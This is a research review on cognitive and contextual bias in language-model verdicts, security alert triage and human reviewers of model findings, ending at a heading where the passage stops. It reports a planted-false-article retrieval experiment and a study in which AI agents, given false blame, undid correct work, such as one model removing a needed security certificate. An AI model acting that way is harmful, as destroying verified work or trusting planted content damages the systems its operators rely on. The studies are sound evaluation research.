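Newer models did much better than GPT-4.1 when they were given the evidence. SIABench, the test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, includes 135 alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic around it. The model can analyse the recording with ordinary security tools before deciding whether the alert is genuine. The table combines SIABench's two sets of alerts.

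| Model | Released | Attacks recognised (of 55) | Harmless alerts dismissed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 54 (98%) | 73 (91%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 52 (95%) | 80 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 2025 | 51 (93%) | 68 (85%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 47 (85%) | 46 (58%) |

GPT-5 missed 5% of the attacks (95% interval about 2% to 15%), compared with 40% for GPT-4.1. The difference could come from the better model, the supplied evidence or the different attacks, which included password guessing and attempts to overwhelm a server with traffic. GPT-4.1's own results under AIDA show that changing the procedure can make as large a difference.

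SIABench also contains 25 longer investigations with 229 questions in total. On average, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 82% of the questions in an investigation and GPT-5 about 81%, but Claude answered every question correctly in only eight investigations and GPT-5 in only five. The newer models were more persistent. GPT-4o, from May 2024, gave up on 26% of the questions, while GPT-5 gave up on less than 1%. The researchers listed shallow investigation among the three main causes of failure for GPT-4o, but not for GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

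A model that persists on a specific question may still stop early in an open-ended search. Security Today (2026) describes a test in which models had to find malicious events without being told how many there were. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) found only about 2% of them and often stopped because they judged the task complete.

### Making leading questions neutral

The questions in SIABench's longer investigations came from training exercises for security analysts, and many revealed part of the answer. For example, one question was which address was responsible for the port scan (a search for ways into a computer). The researchers rewrote it so that the model first had to say whether there was any evidence of a scan. They also removed clues such as the type of file an attacker had used. Fourteen security researchers and professionals rated examples of the changes and generally agreed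 that the new questions were closer to real investigations.

An appendix gives two examples in which leading questions had opposite effects. When asked the leading question about the port scan, GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong address from a summary of the traffic. When the question was neutral, it compared connections to individual ports and chose the right address. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, did better with a leading question. Asked for the address of the PHP file (a type of web page) that an attacker had visited, it searched for PHP files and found the answer. When the neutral question asked only whether the attacker had visited any file, Claude searched for programs and compressed archives, found nothing useful and gave up.

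Two examples cannot show which effect is more common. They also show only one answer to each wording, so ordinary variation between runs may explain the differences. In the second example, the neutral question left out a useful fact as well as an assumption.

More importantly, the leading questions asked about events that had happened, a port scan and the attacker's visit to a PHP file. The danger is that a leading question may cause a model to report a scan that never happened. Measuring that risk would require asking both the leading and the neutral question about traffic without a scan, and comparing how often the model reports one.

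### Models released in late 2026

Models from the second half of 2026 score well at a related task. Edge Delta's *Noise Bench*, updated on 24 October 2026, tests whether models can identify which alerts about failing computer systems should wake an engineer. A model scores zero on a batch of alerts if it suppresses even one incident of the highest severity. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.961, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.954 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.932. With only 17 scenarios, the ranking of the top models is not very reliable. The test also supplies the background information that a good engineer would look up, and it covers faults rather than attackers who hide their activity.

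Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports a Cisco security test in which GPT-6 Cyber was best at attacking systems, while other models were better at investigating and repairing them. Skill at attack therefore does not reliably predict which model will investigate best.

Longer investigations do not guarantee better answers. In a test published on Hugging Face, models had to diagnose computer failures. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and solved 46% of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and solved 30%. Both models date from the first half of 2026. Models that investigated for too long tended to report symptoms that had merely occurred at the same time as the fault.

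Newer models may also differ from GPT-4.1 because many of them reason at length before they answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025, showed almost no bias on one problem type when it used extended reasoning. GPT-4.1 has no such mode, so current models may handle contrary evidence differently in the same investigations.

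## Language-model verdicts under irrelevant or false context

The alerts in the previous section differed in many ways at once, so it was rarely clear what caused a wrong verdict. A cleaner test keeps the facts of a case fixed, adds a hint or a false claim, and counts the verdicts that change. The fingerprint experiments of 2006 worked this way, but no published study appears to have repeated them on language models. No one appears to have given a model Sunde and Dror's evidence file with and without the suspect's confession, either. The closest studies test models as jurors, judges of written answers, readers of captioned pictures and web researchers.

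The most closely related test uses murder mysteries. In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin added irrelevant details about gender, race and relationships to otherwise neutral stories. The details influenced every model's conclusions, even when the model's output stated that they had no bearing on the case. Such a statement is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored the details.

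### Models as jurors and judges

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) repeats a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all from 2024. The researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations (one or five) and the delay before anyone reported the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). They collected 2,304 responses, 96 for each of the 24 versions.

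On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64% and people put it at 59%, but the models voted guilty only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. The models evidently demanded more certainty before convicting, so their low conviction rate does not show that they were less biased. Like people, they were biased against White defendants and thought guilt more likely when there were five allegations. They also thought guilt more likely when the delay was shorter, which people did not, partly because they expected the memories to be stronger, and that may be a reasonable inference.

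Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) repeated another jury experiment with GPT-4o in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*. The model voted guilty in 9.4% of 5,600 responses, and it became more cautious about reported matches after reading an official report on the weaknesses of firearms evidence. The experiment tests how a juror interprets an examiner's conclusion, so it cannot show whether a suggestive fact would sway a model that compared the bullets itself.

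*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with professionals. In the original human experiment, 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys, read simplified versions of six real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last, and some also had to give an interim rating after the first half. Bessis and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 720 times each. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

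| | Final rating only | Interim and final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The order of the evidence affected GPT-4o about as much as it affected people, but it affected GPT-5.2 much less. Telling the models to act as legal experts, be meticulous or prepare to justify their ratings did not reliably remove the effect, though telling GPT-4o to be meticulous reduced it by about 0.3 points.

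This order effect is a bias, because the evidence was the same in both orders, but it is not confirmation bias. Someone defending a view formed from the first half would give higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came first. People and models gave higher ratings when it came last, and an interim rating, which might have committed them to their first view, made the later evidence count for more. The task also leaves out most of an investigation, since somebody had already found the evidence and sorted it into two halves.

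### Halo and victim effects

People tend to let one impressive fact about a person or company influence unrelated judgements, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. They also tend to see victims as more moral than other people. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 for both effects and compared the results with published findings for people.

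| What changed in the story | What Liu measured | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Rise in the student's moral rating (9-point scale) | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| The company accused of discrimination is prestigious | Compensation, compared with an ordinary company | 3 times | 1.6 to 3.1 times |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Extra time in prison | 8 months | −3 to +13 months |
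| The expert witness comes from Ohio State, not Yale | Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence (10-point scale) | 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The victim effect was at least as strong in every model as in people. The halo effects were mostly weaker, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured plaintiffs against a prestigious company about as much as people do, and DeepSeek V3.1 added more prison time for the doctor than people do.

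In earlier research, people thought less of an assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy. Liu found no such effect in the models, but only two of them rated both versions of the story. Those two models gave the highest possible score each time, so the scale may have been too short to reveal a difference.

The human figures come from other studies with different stories, which could explain some of the gaps. Liu also used one story per comparison and averaged ten valid answers to each version, which is a small number given how much the answers varied. Gemini's compensation awards, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

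### Prestige and wording

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on invented decisions in ten fields. They wrote each case in two versions that differed only in a detail they considered irrelevant. An authority cue changed the prestige of a source, such as Harvard versus a community college. A framing cue changed the wording but not the meaning, so that "95% of patients survived" became "5% of patients died". A third type of cue changed a person's name or race.

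Authority cues changed 5.8% of verdicts on average, framing cues 5.0% and demographic cues 2.2%. These rates varied widely between fields. In finance, authority cues changed 22.6% of investment recommendations and framing cues 20.4%. Authority cues changed 10.9% of hiring decisions but only 2.8% of decisions in criminal justice. Each figure for a single field comes from only about 110 pairs of verdicts, so the 95% interval for the 22.6% runs from about 16% to 32%.

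Basu and Chakraborty also made trivial edits, such as replacing "significant" with "substantial", which changed about 5% of verdicts. Subtracting that baseline leaves an average effect of 0.8 percentage points for authority and none for framing, while the effect in finance is still 15 to 18 points. But each model needs its own baseline, because 5% cannot be right for all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and two others changed their verdicts in less than 1.5% of the real tests, so trivial edits are very unlikely to have changed 5% of their verdicts.

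Some of the authority effect in finance may also be justified. In one case, a recommendation came from either a leading analyst at JP Morgan or an amateur investor's blog. The company's published results were the same in both versions, but a reader could reasonably expect the professional to know more. The framing effect can't be justified this way, because both wordings gave the same information.

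Basu and Chakraborty reduced the changes in seven of nine models by having the models only extract the facts, then applying a fixed rule to reach the decision. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. The method also requires someone to write the rule in advance, which is easier for a loan application than for an unfamiliar network attack.

### Changes beyond chance

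A study with no control condition can produce much larger numbers. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) report that 45 models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. In their example of confirmation bias, someone with a fever and a sore throat assumes it is flu, and a doctor mentions possible signs of strep but says it is too early to tell. Choosing flu medicine counts as biased. The test has no version that leaves out the assumption, so it can't show whether a model would have chosen flu medicine anyway.

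Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had language models choose the better of two answers to a question. They sent each of 972 original prompts twice to measure how often a verdict changed when the prompt was identical. They then sent 13,251 altered prompts with cues such as an invented citation, an emotional tone or a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. The excess change rate is the rate of changed verdicts for altered prompts minus the rate for repeated ones. For five models released in 2026, it averaged between 8.6 and 11.3 verdicts per 100 across the tests, with a median of 9.7.

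The subtraction matters because the models differ so much in consistency. When the researchers sent the same prompts again, using prompts based on ordinary user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8%. A raw count would therefore make Haiku look about five times as biased as Sol even if the cue had no effect.

The repeated prompts serve as a control, like the pairs without hints in Dror and Charlton's experiment, so the 9.7 is comparable to their excess of 8.3 points, not to the widely cited 17%. The similarity of the two numbers means little because the human figure is so uncertain.

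The 9.7 is also an average over very different cues. The researchers counted a cue as biasing a model only if the 95% interval for the excess lay entirely above 5 verdicts per 100. By that criterion, the claim that most people prefer an answer, which is the cue most like hearing a colleague's opinion, did not bias any of the five models, and neither did swapping the order of the answers. The cues with strong effects changed the answers themselves, by making the tone emotional, padding the better answer or adding an invented citation to it. Some of the 9.7 may therefore be sound judgement, since an emotional rewrite may be less clear and a judge may be right to distrust an implausible citation.

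Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Under most cues, these models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those they had given with more than 90%. The simple model of fingerprint examiners described earlier also predicts that hints mainly change borderline decisions. However, emotional tone and citations on the better answer changed many confident verdicts too.

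Completely irrelevant material may have less effect on verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that adding it to users' requests barely changed the performance of most models judging whether the requests were safe. This does not rule out an effect on individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in overall performance.

### False captions

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested a situation closer to that of an examiner who reads the case file before looking at the evidence. They showed six models 499 pictures of odd scenes and asked about the odd feature. In one condition, each picture came with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, answered 26.3% of the questions correctly with the picture alone and 7.9% when the false sentence was added.

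The other five models did better with the false sentence than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. The prompt with the false sentence also told the model to give priority to the picture, which may help explain the improvement.

A second comparison avoids most of this problem. The model first described the picture, and a separate request then combined the description with the sentence to produce an answer. The model could read the sentence while describing the picture in only one of the two versions.

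| Model | Sentence visible from the start | Sentence withheld until the second step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 58.8% |

Withholding the false sentence helped five of the six models. This tests the main idea of sequential unmasking, which is to record what the evidence shows before learning the context, more directly than most research on forensic examiners does. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the false sentence used. When shown the picture and sentence together, GPT-5.1 got 7.9% right on the full set, with sentences written by Gemini 3 Flash, and 68% right on 100 of the pictures with sentences rewritten by GPT-4o.

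The sentences were false evidence about the pictures, not irrelevant facts like a confession. The pictures were also chosen to contradict common sense, so relying on the sentences was a worse strategy than it would be with ordinary captions.

### One planted article

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four imaginary worlds with 15,476 linked articles and asked models questions that they could answer only by searching. In half the runs, the first search returned a false article at the top of the results. Several other articles still contained the true answer, and the models could search and read for up to 100 rounds. Each model attempted 587 questions ten times in each condition.

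| | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 (2024) | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

In one example, the true penalty for breaking an invented law was $2.5 million. The planted article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and called the true figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read only that article and gave the false answer with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million. On average, it searched or read 6.6 times with the planted article and 6.5 times without it, so it hardly investigated further when the articles conflicted.

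The people used the same search tool and did not know which questions had a planted article. Shah and Ozgur report the human scores only as a check that the questions were answerable. The same questions appeared in both conditions. It is also unclear how many answers the 93% score is based on, since exactly 50 answers cannot produce it. The gap is still far too large for these details to explain.

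The experiment resembles wartime deception more than contextual bias, since somebody planted false evidence on the point in question. But a deceiver usually exploits what the target already believes, and these models had no beliefs about an imaginary world. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models trusted the article because it came first. They did not test the article lower in the results, so its confident wording may have mattered as much. The test also doesn't show how often a model would wrongly reject a true article that contradicted several others. All the models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

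### False accusations

An investigator may also have to defend a correct conclusion against somebody who says it is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which an AI agent either completed work correctly or took over correct work from an earlier session. The agent then encountered a false claim, in a message or file, that the work had caused a later problem. It could see why the work had been done that way but could not access the facts that would disprove the claim. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

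In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed an approved security certificate for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections. The researchers measured the damage by replaying 60 connections to the site, all of which fail without the certificate.

The share of runs in which an agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All 14 models were released in 2026 and ran in the same software, Claude Code. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code but 43.1% in OpenCode, a rival program.

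Qwen3.5 9B, the weakest model overall, accepted the blame and then made the change in 95% of its damaging runs. Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence that supported the existing work before making the change in 59% of its damaging runs. Agents were also hardly better at protecting work they had just completed and checked than work they had inherited, although confirmation bias should make them defend their own conclusions more strongly.

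These rates have no human comparison, and the test has no control condition in which the agent receives a neutral message about the same problem. Some agents might have altered the work even without an accusation. Most of the tasks also involve repairing or maintaining something, so they show how an agent acts under pressure rather than how it reaches a verdict.

Mao and colleagues tested two safeguards that prevented much of the damage. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, a rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in reduced it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that never admitted a mistake would have scored perfectly.

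## People reviewing a machine's findings

In a security operations centre, a person often reads a language model's report and then decides what to do about the alert. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) describes a survey in which 39% of respondents used AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Security teams in the survey never investigated or validated 55% of their alerts, which explains why they want a model to make the first pass. The survey came from Dropzone AI, which sells such a model. The error rate that matters in these workplaces is the combined rate of the model and the reviewer, which depends on what the reviewer does when the model is wrong.

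Automation bias means giving a machine's answer more weight than its track record justifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine, and that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Agreeing with a machine is not enough to show bias, because a reviewer has good reason to trust a tool that is nearly always right.

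*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A reviewer who reads only the alerts a model escalates can correct its false alarms but will never see the attacks it dismissed. In ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1's best ordinary method missed 91 attacks, and even a perfect reviewer who read only the escalated alerts could not have recovered any of them.

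### Scores and biographies attached to faces at random

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown criminal with a large database and returns a list of similar faces, often with a confidence score for each. A person then decides whether any of them is the criminal. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka tested whether information shown with the faces affects that decision. Their 149 participants were American adults recruited online, who presumably had no training in comparing faces.

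Each participant did two tasks. In both, they compared a surveillance picture of a robber with three candidates that the software had supposedly found, rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, and chose one candidate or none. In one task the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other they had short biographies. The researchers randomly assigned the scores and biographies to the faces. All the candidates were presumably innocent, so anyone who chose one made a mistake. There were 110 people who made this mistake in the score task and 84 in the biography task.

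| Information shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of mistaken identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison during the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed people's ratings of how similar the faces looked (p < 0.001) but had no clear effect on whom they identified. The 95% interval for the share who chose the top-scored face was about 26% to 43%, so the scores may still have had a modest effect. The biographies had a weaker effect on the ratings (p = 0.058 overall), but the man with similar convictions received about half of the mistaken identifications. A criminal record therefore influenced the choice more than a score of 98 did.

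All the faces in the score task were White and all those in the biography task were Black, so comparing the two tasks can't show that biographies sway people more than scores. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, which leaves more room for bias. Participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen, so some may have noticed that a man had been in prison without realising that this gave him an alibi.

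The participants also knew nothing about the software's record. A score of 98 from reliable software is a good reason to suspect someone, but it isn't a good reason to report that the face looks more similar. The experiment shows that a machine's score can change what people report seeing, though it can't show how much weight the score deserved.

An earlier experiment with fingerprint examiners is closer to professional work. According to Stewart and Kukucka, Dror and colleagues ran database searches in 2012 and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners, who thought the software had ranked them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

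### Knowing an earlier verdict

A reviewer usually sees a verdict as well as a score. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested how an earlier verdict affected 195 people, also recruited online. Each participant watched 36 videos, about five seconds long, of a man walking down a corridor. After each video they read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had judged the next picture to be a match, had judged it not to be, or had not seen it. They then saw the picture and decided for themselves. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of six.

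| Super-recogniser's verdict | Picture of the same man | Picture of a different man |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 5.01 | 4.53 |
| None | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| "No match" | 4.53 | 5.00 |

A false "no match" reduced correct answers from 82.3% to 75.5% (p < 0.001), while a false "match" reduced them by about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. True verdicts helped when the men were different people but had almost no effect when they were the same person. The super-recogniser was right exactly half the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and average accuracy was 4.77 with an earlier verdict and 4.83 without one.

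When the verdict was a false "no match", people took about 3.9 seconds to answer, compared with 2.9 when there was no verdict, and were less confident. They seem to have noticed the conflict and sometimes resolved it in the expert's favour, rather than simply copying the verdict. This was fairly reasonable, since nobody had told them that the expert did no better than chance.

Participants with better face memory were no more resistant, but only one of them qualified as a super-recogniser, so the experiment shows little about real experts. The adviser was also presented as a person rather than a machine. Curley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which invented verdicts from a face-matching algorithm swayed people who had been told to disregard them, and another in which verdicts attributed to a human had the same effect.

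Both 2025 experiments tested people who had no professional stake in the answer, which probably matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of those nine, five used online workers, and the few that tested experts on their real tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. Face-comparison results are therefore a poor guide to how often a security analyst would accept a model's mistake.

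### How a bias passes from a model to its reviewer

Dror distinguishes two ways bias can spread through an investigation. In a bias cascade, the same irrelevant information reaches one person after another. In a bias snowball, each person influenced by that information also passes on a conclusion, so the next person receives both.

In the USB example, suppose the ticket mentions the employee's false confession, while the logs show only that somebody inserted a stick at 18:40. A model reads both and writes, "At 18:40 the employee connected a USB stick and copied the customer list." If the reviewer also reads about the confession, the result is a bias cascade. It becomes a bias snowball when the reviewer reads the model's narrative before the logs. The reviewer then finds the 18:40 entry and takes it as confirmation of the narrative, although the entry would be there whether or not the employee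 had copied anything. When the reviewer marks the case "verified", a manager has a confession, a log analysis and an apparently independent check, but the analysis and the check both depend on the false confession.

Review works best when the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of alerts, and a reviewer working alone would also be wrong about 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer misses the model's error on 1% of alerts. If the reviewer accepts half of the model's wrong verdicts unchecked and judges the others as well as usual, the figure rises to 5.5%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases but catches half as many of the model's mistakes in the second.

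Courts have begun to recognise the problem in forensic science. In April 2024 an Oregon court refused to admit evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions beforehand. The second examiner in the Mayfield case had also known the first one's conclusion beforehand.

Bias can also snowball backwards, from the people who use a finding to the examiner who made it. Dror describes prosecutors who press examiners to reconsider or reword their reports. A reviewer could do the same to a model by telling it that its verdict looks wrong. If the model changed its verdict in response, its agreement with the reviewer would look independent when it wasn't.

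Asking the model to check particular evidence is safer. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou's *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (2026) describes a case from a university SOC in which a model investigated an alert about an attempted attack on a database through a website. The model relied on the alert's name and the sender's bad reputation, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for a picture whose file name contained "Reverse(1)". The model changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

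Banstola and colleagues' published instructions already tell the model to inspect such traffic and not to rely too much on reputation scores, so the human check added something in this case. But the reviewer had helped build the tool, and the evaluation covered only eight tickets, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary analyst would have asked.

### The trial of 148 analysts

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran a much larger trial in July and August 2025. It reports that it randomly assigned 148 people with varying levels of security experience to investigate two simulated alerts with or without Dropzone AI's tool. One alert concerned a cloud storage folder and the other a series of failed logins. People with the tool were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second.

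It is unclear what the accuracy figures mean. The alliance's announcement and its summary of *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the full report, do not specify whether they are relative percentages or percentage points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives different results:

| Alert | With the tool | Without it | Difference in points | Relative difference |
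|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 86% | 11 | 13% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 81% | 4 | 5% |

Neither column of differences gives 22 and 29. The vendor, Dropzone AI, also describes these figures inconsistently. It writes in one place that people with the tool were 22–29% more likely to reach the correct conclusion, which implies relative percentages, but its page for *Beyond the Hype* uses the same figures for accuracy "in identifying required actions". The larger numbers may measure whether people chose the right response, and the smaller ones whether they reached the right verdict.

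If the smaller numbers are shares of participants and the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the 11-point gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. For the 4-point gain it runs from about −8 to 16 points, so the tool may not have improved verdicts on the second alert.

The alliance does not state who paid for the trial. It describes Dropzone as a corporate member that "supports the project" but has no influence on the content. Dropzone calls itself a partner in the study but also calls the study independent. Dropzone sells the tool under test and so has an interest in the result, which is a reason to want the full counts.

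A more serious limitation is that none of these accounts gives the tool's accuracy when used alone or mentions a case in which it was wrong. Both alerts had already been escalated, and the analysts' task was to validate a finding of malicious activity. If the tool was right both times, someone who approved its answer without reading the evidence would have scored as well as a careful analyst.

Both groups were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review argues that the improvement therefore did not come from overreliance, but a person can rely too much on a tool without feeling unusually confident. To detect overreliance, researchers need to observe what people do when the tool is wrong.

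An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose analysts are right 86% of the time alone, 97% of the time when the tool is right, and 40% of the time when it is wrong because they tend to follow it. If the tool's accuracy is a, their accuracy with it is:

0.97a + 0.40(1 − a).

Reviewers' overall accuracy with the tool exceeds 86% only if the tool is right on more than about 81% of alerts. A trial in which the tool is always right can measure their 97% accuracy, but not their 40% accuracy when the tool is wrong. The 40% may matter more in real work, since an attacker who learns what misleads the tool can make sure it is wrong.

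### Judging before or after seeing the verdict

Having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the model's verdict can limit automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI. An AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A model's report that links each claim to the relevant log entry should therefore be safer than a fluent narrative that the reviewer would have to reconstruct to check.

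Reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing a machine's finding can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Over 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

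The researchers divide the 38 errors by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. But an expert can only make this error if they start with the right answer and then receive wrong advice. If that happened in 200 of the assessments, for example, the experts would have followed the wrong advice 19% of the time. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

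The 7% can't be compared directly with the similar fall in accuracy that a false "no match" caused in the face experiment, where people saw the verdict before the picture. The 7% is a share of all assessments, while the fall is a difference between conditions, and the tasks and participants had little in common. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the order makes no difference. A direct test would give the same cases and the same wrong advice to two randomly chosen groups and have only one group record a judgement before seeing the advice. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), there is little research even on the broader question of how signals of a model's reliability affect security analysts' escalation decisions.

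Recording a judgement first, like sequential unmasking, also makes later changes of mind visible. The 38 reversals could be counted only because the experts had written down their original estimates. Stewart and Kukucka likewise recommend that facial recognition software hide its scores until the user has recorded a decision, though they acknowledge that this might not prevent bias.

A SOC analyst who fully investigates every alert before reading the model's report saves no time, and a team that already leaves half its alerts unexamined can't work this way. The team could investigate a random sample of alerts like this, including some that the model dismissed, and use the results to estimate how often its reviewers accept the model's mistakes. For other alerts, the software could show the records that the model collected and withhold the model's verdict until the analyst had given one. This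 would be quicker, but the analyst, like AIDA's Adversary and Judge, would still see only what the model had searched for.

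## How to compare human and model failure rates

In April 2026 a team at Amazon Web Services published a comparison in which an AI agent recognised more attacks than human security analysts do. The human figures came from different cases, so the comparison can't show which is better. Researchers would have to give people and models the same material to find out, and even then equal error rates might not mean equal risk.

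### Human figures without a human test

For *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built 794 test cases from 129 patterns in real security incidents, using a language model to vary the details. They replayed each case in Amazon's cloud to produce genuine logs. The cases comprise 475 attacks and 319 harmless alerts. The human figures below are for Tier-2 analysts, who investigate the alerts that first-line analysts escalate.

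| | Attacks recognised | Harmless alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 97.1% | 73.4% |
| Human analysts | 85–90% | 70–80% |

The paper attributes the human figures to "SOC operational data". It gives no citation, number of analysts or dates, and it reports no human triage of the 794 cases. Two of its tables are supposed to compare the agent with human analysts, but neither has a row for people.

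Five security engineers read the cases, but only to set the correct answers. They started from labels that software had produced by matching the simulated actions to the logs. They agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions, which suggests the answers were fairly clear to someone with those labels. An analyst who starts with only an alert has a harder task.

Operational data also give a poor estimate of the share of attacks that analysts recognise, because they omit misses that nobody discovered. Suppose a SOC's records show that its analysts caught 90 attacks and missed 10, an apparent sensitivity of 90%. If the analysts also closed alerts for 30 other attacks that were never discovered, their true sensitivity is 69%. A SOC can avoid this problem only by planting attacks itself or re-examining a sample of closed alerts.

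Begimher and colleagues combine the two rates into one score that gives extra weight to recognising attacks. With S for the share of attacks recognised, R for the share of harmless alerts dismissed and β = 3, they print the formula as:

score = (1 + β²) × S × R / (β² × S + R).

The usual formula has β² × R + S in the denominator. The difference decides who wins.

| | Printed formula | Usual formula |
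|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| People (middle of each range) | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The paper reports 0.942 for the agent and about 0.86 for people, but the formula it prints would put people slightly ahead. The team evidently used the usual formula and misprinted it.

In another set of results, the agent reportedly made at least three new discoveries in 64.6% of attack cases and at least five in 68.4%. These figures can't both be right, because every case with at least five discoveries also has at least three. Measuring discoveries is still useful, because an agent can reach the right verdict by repeating the alert without investigating. Across ten runs, the agent's scores varied by only one to three percentage points, so its results are much better documented than the human ones.

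### What a sound human baseline needs

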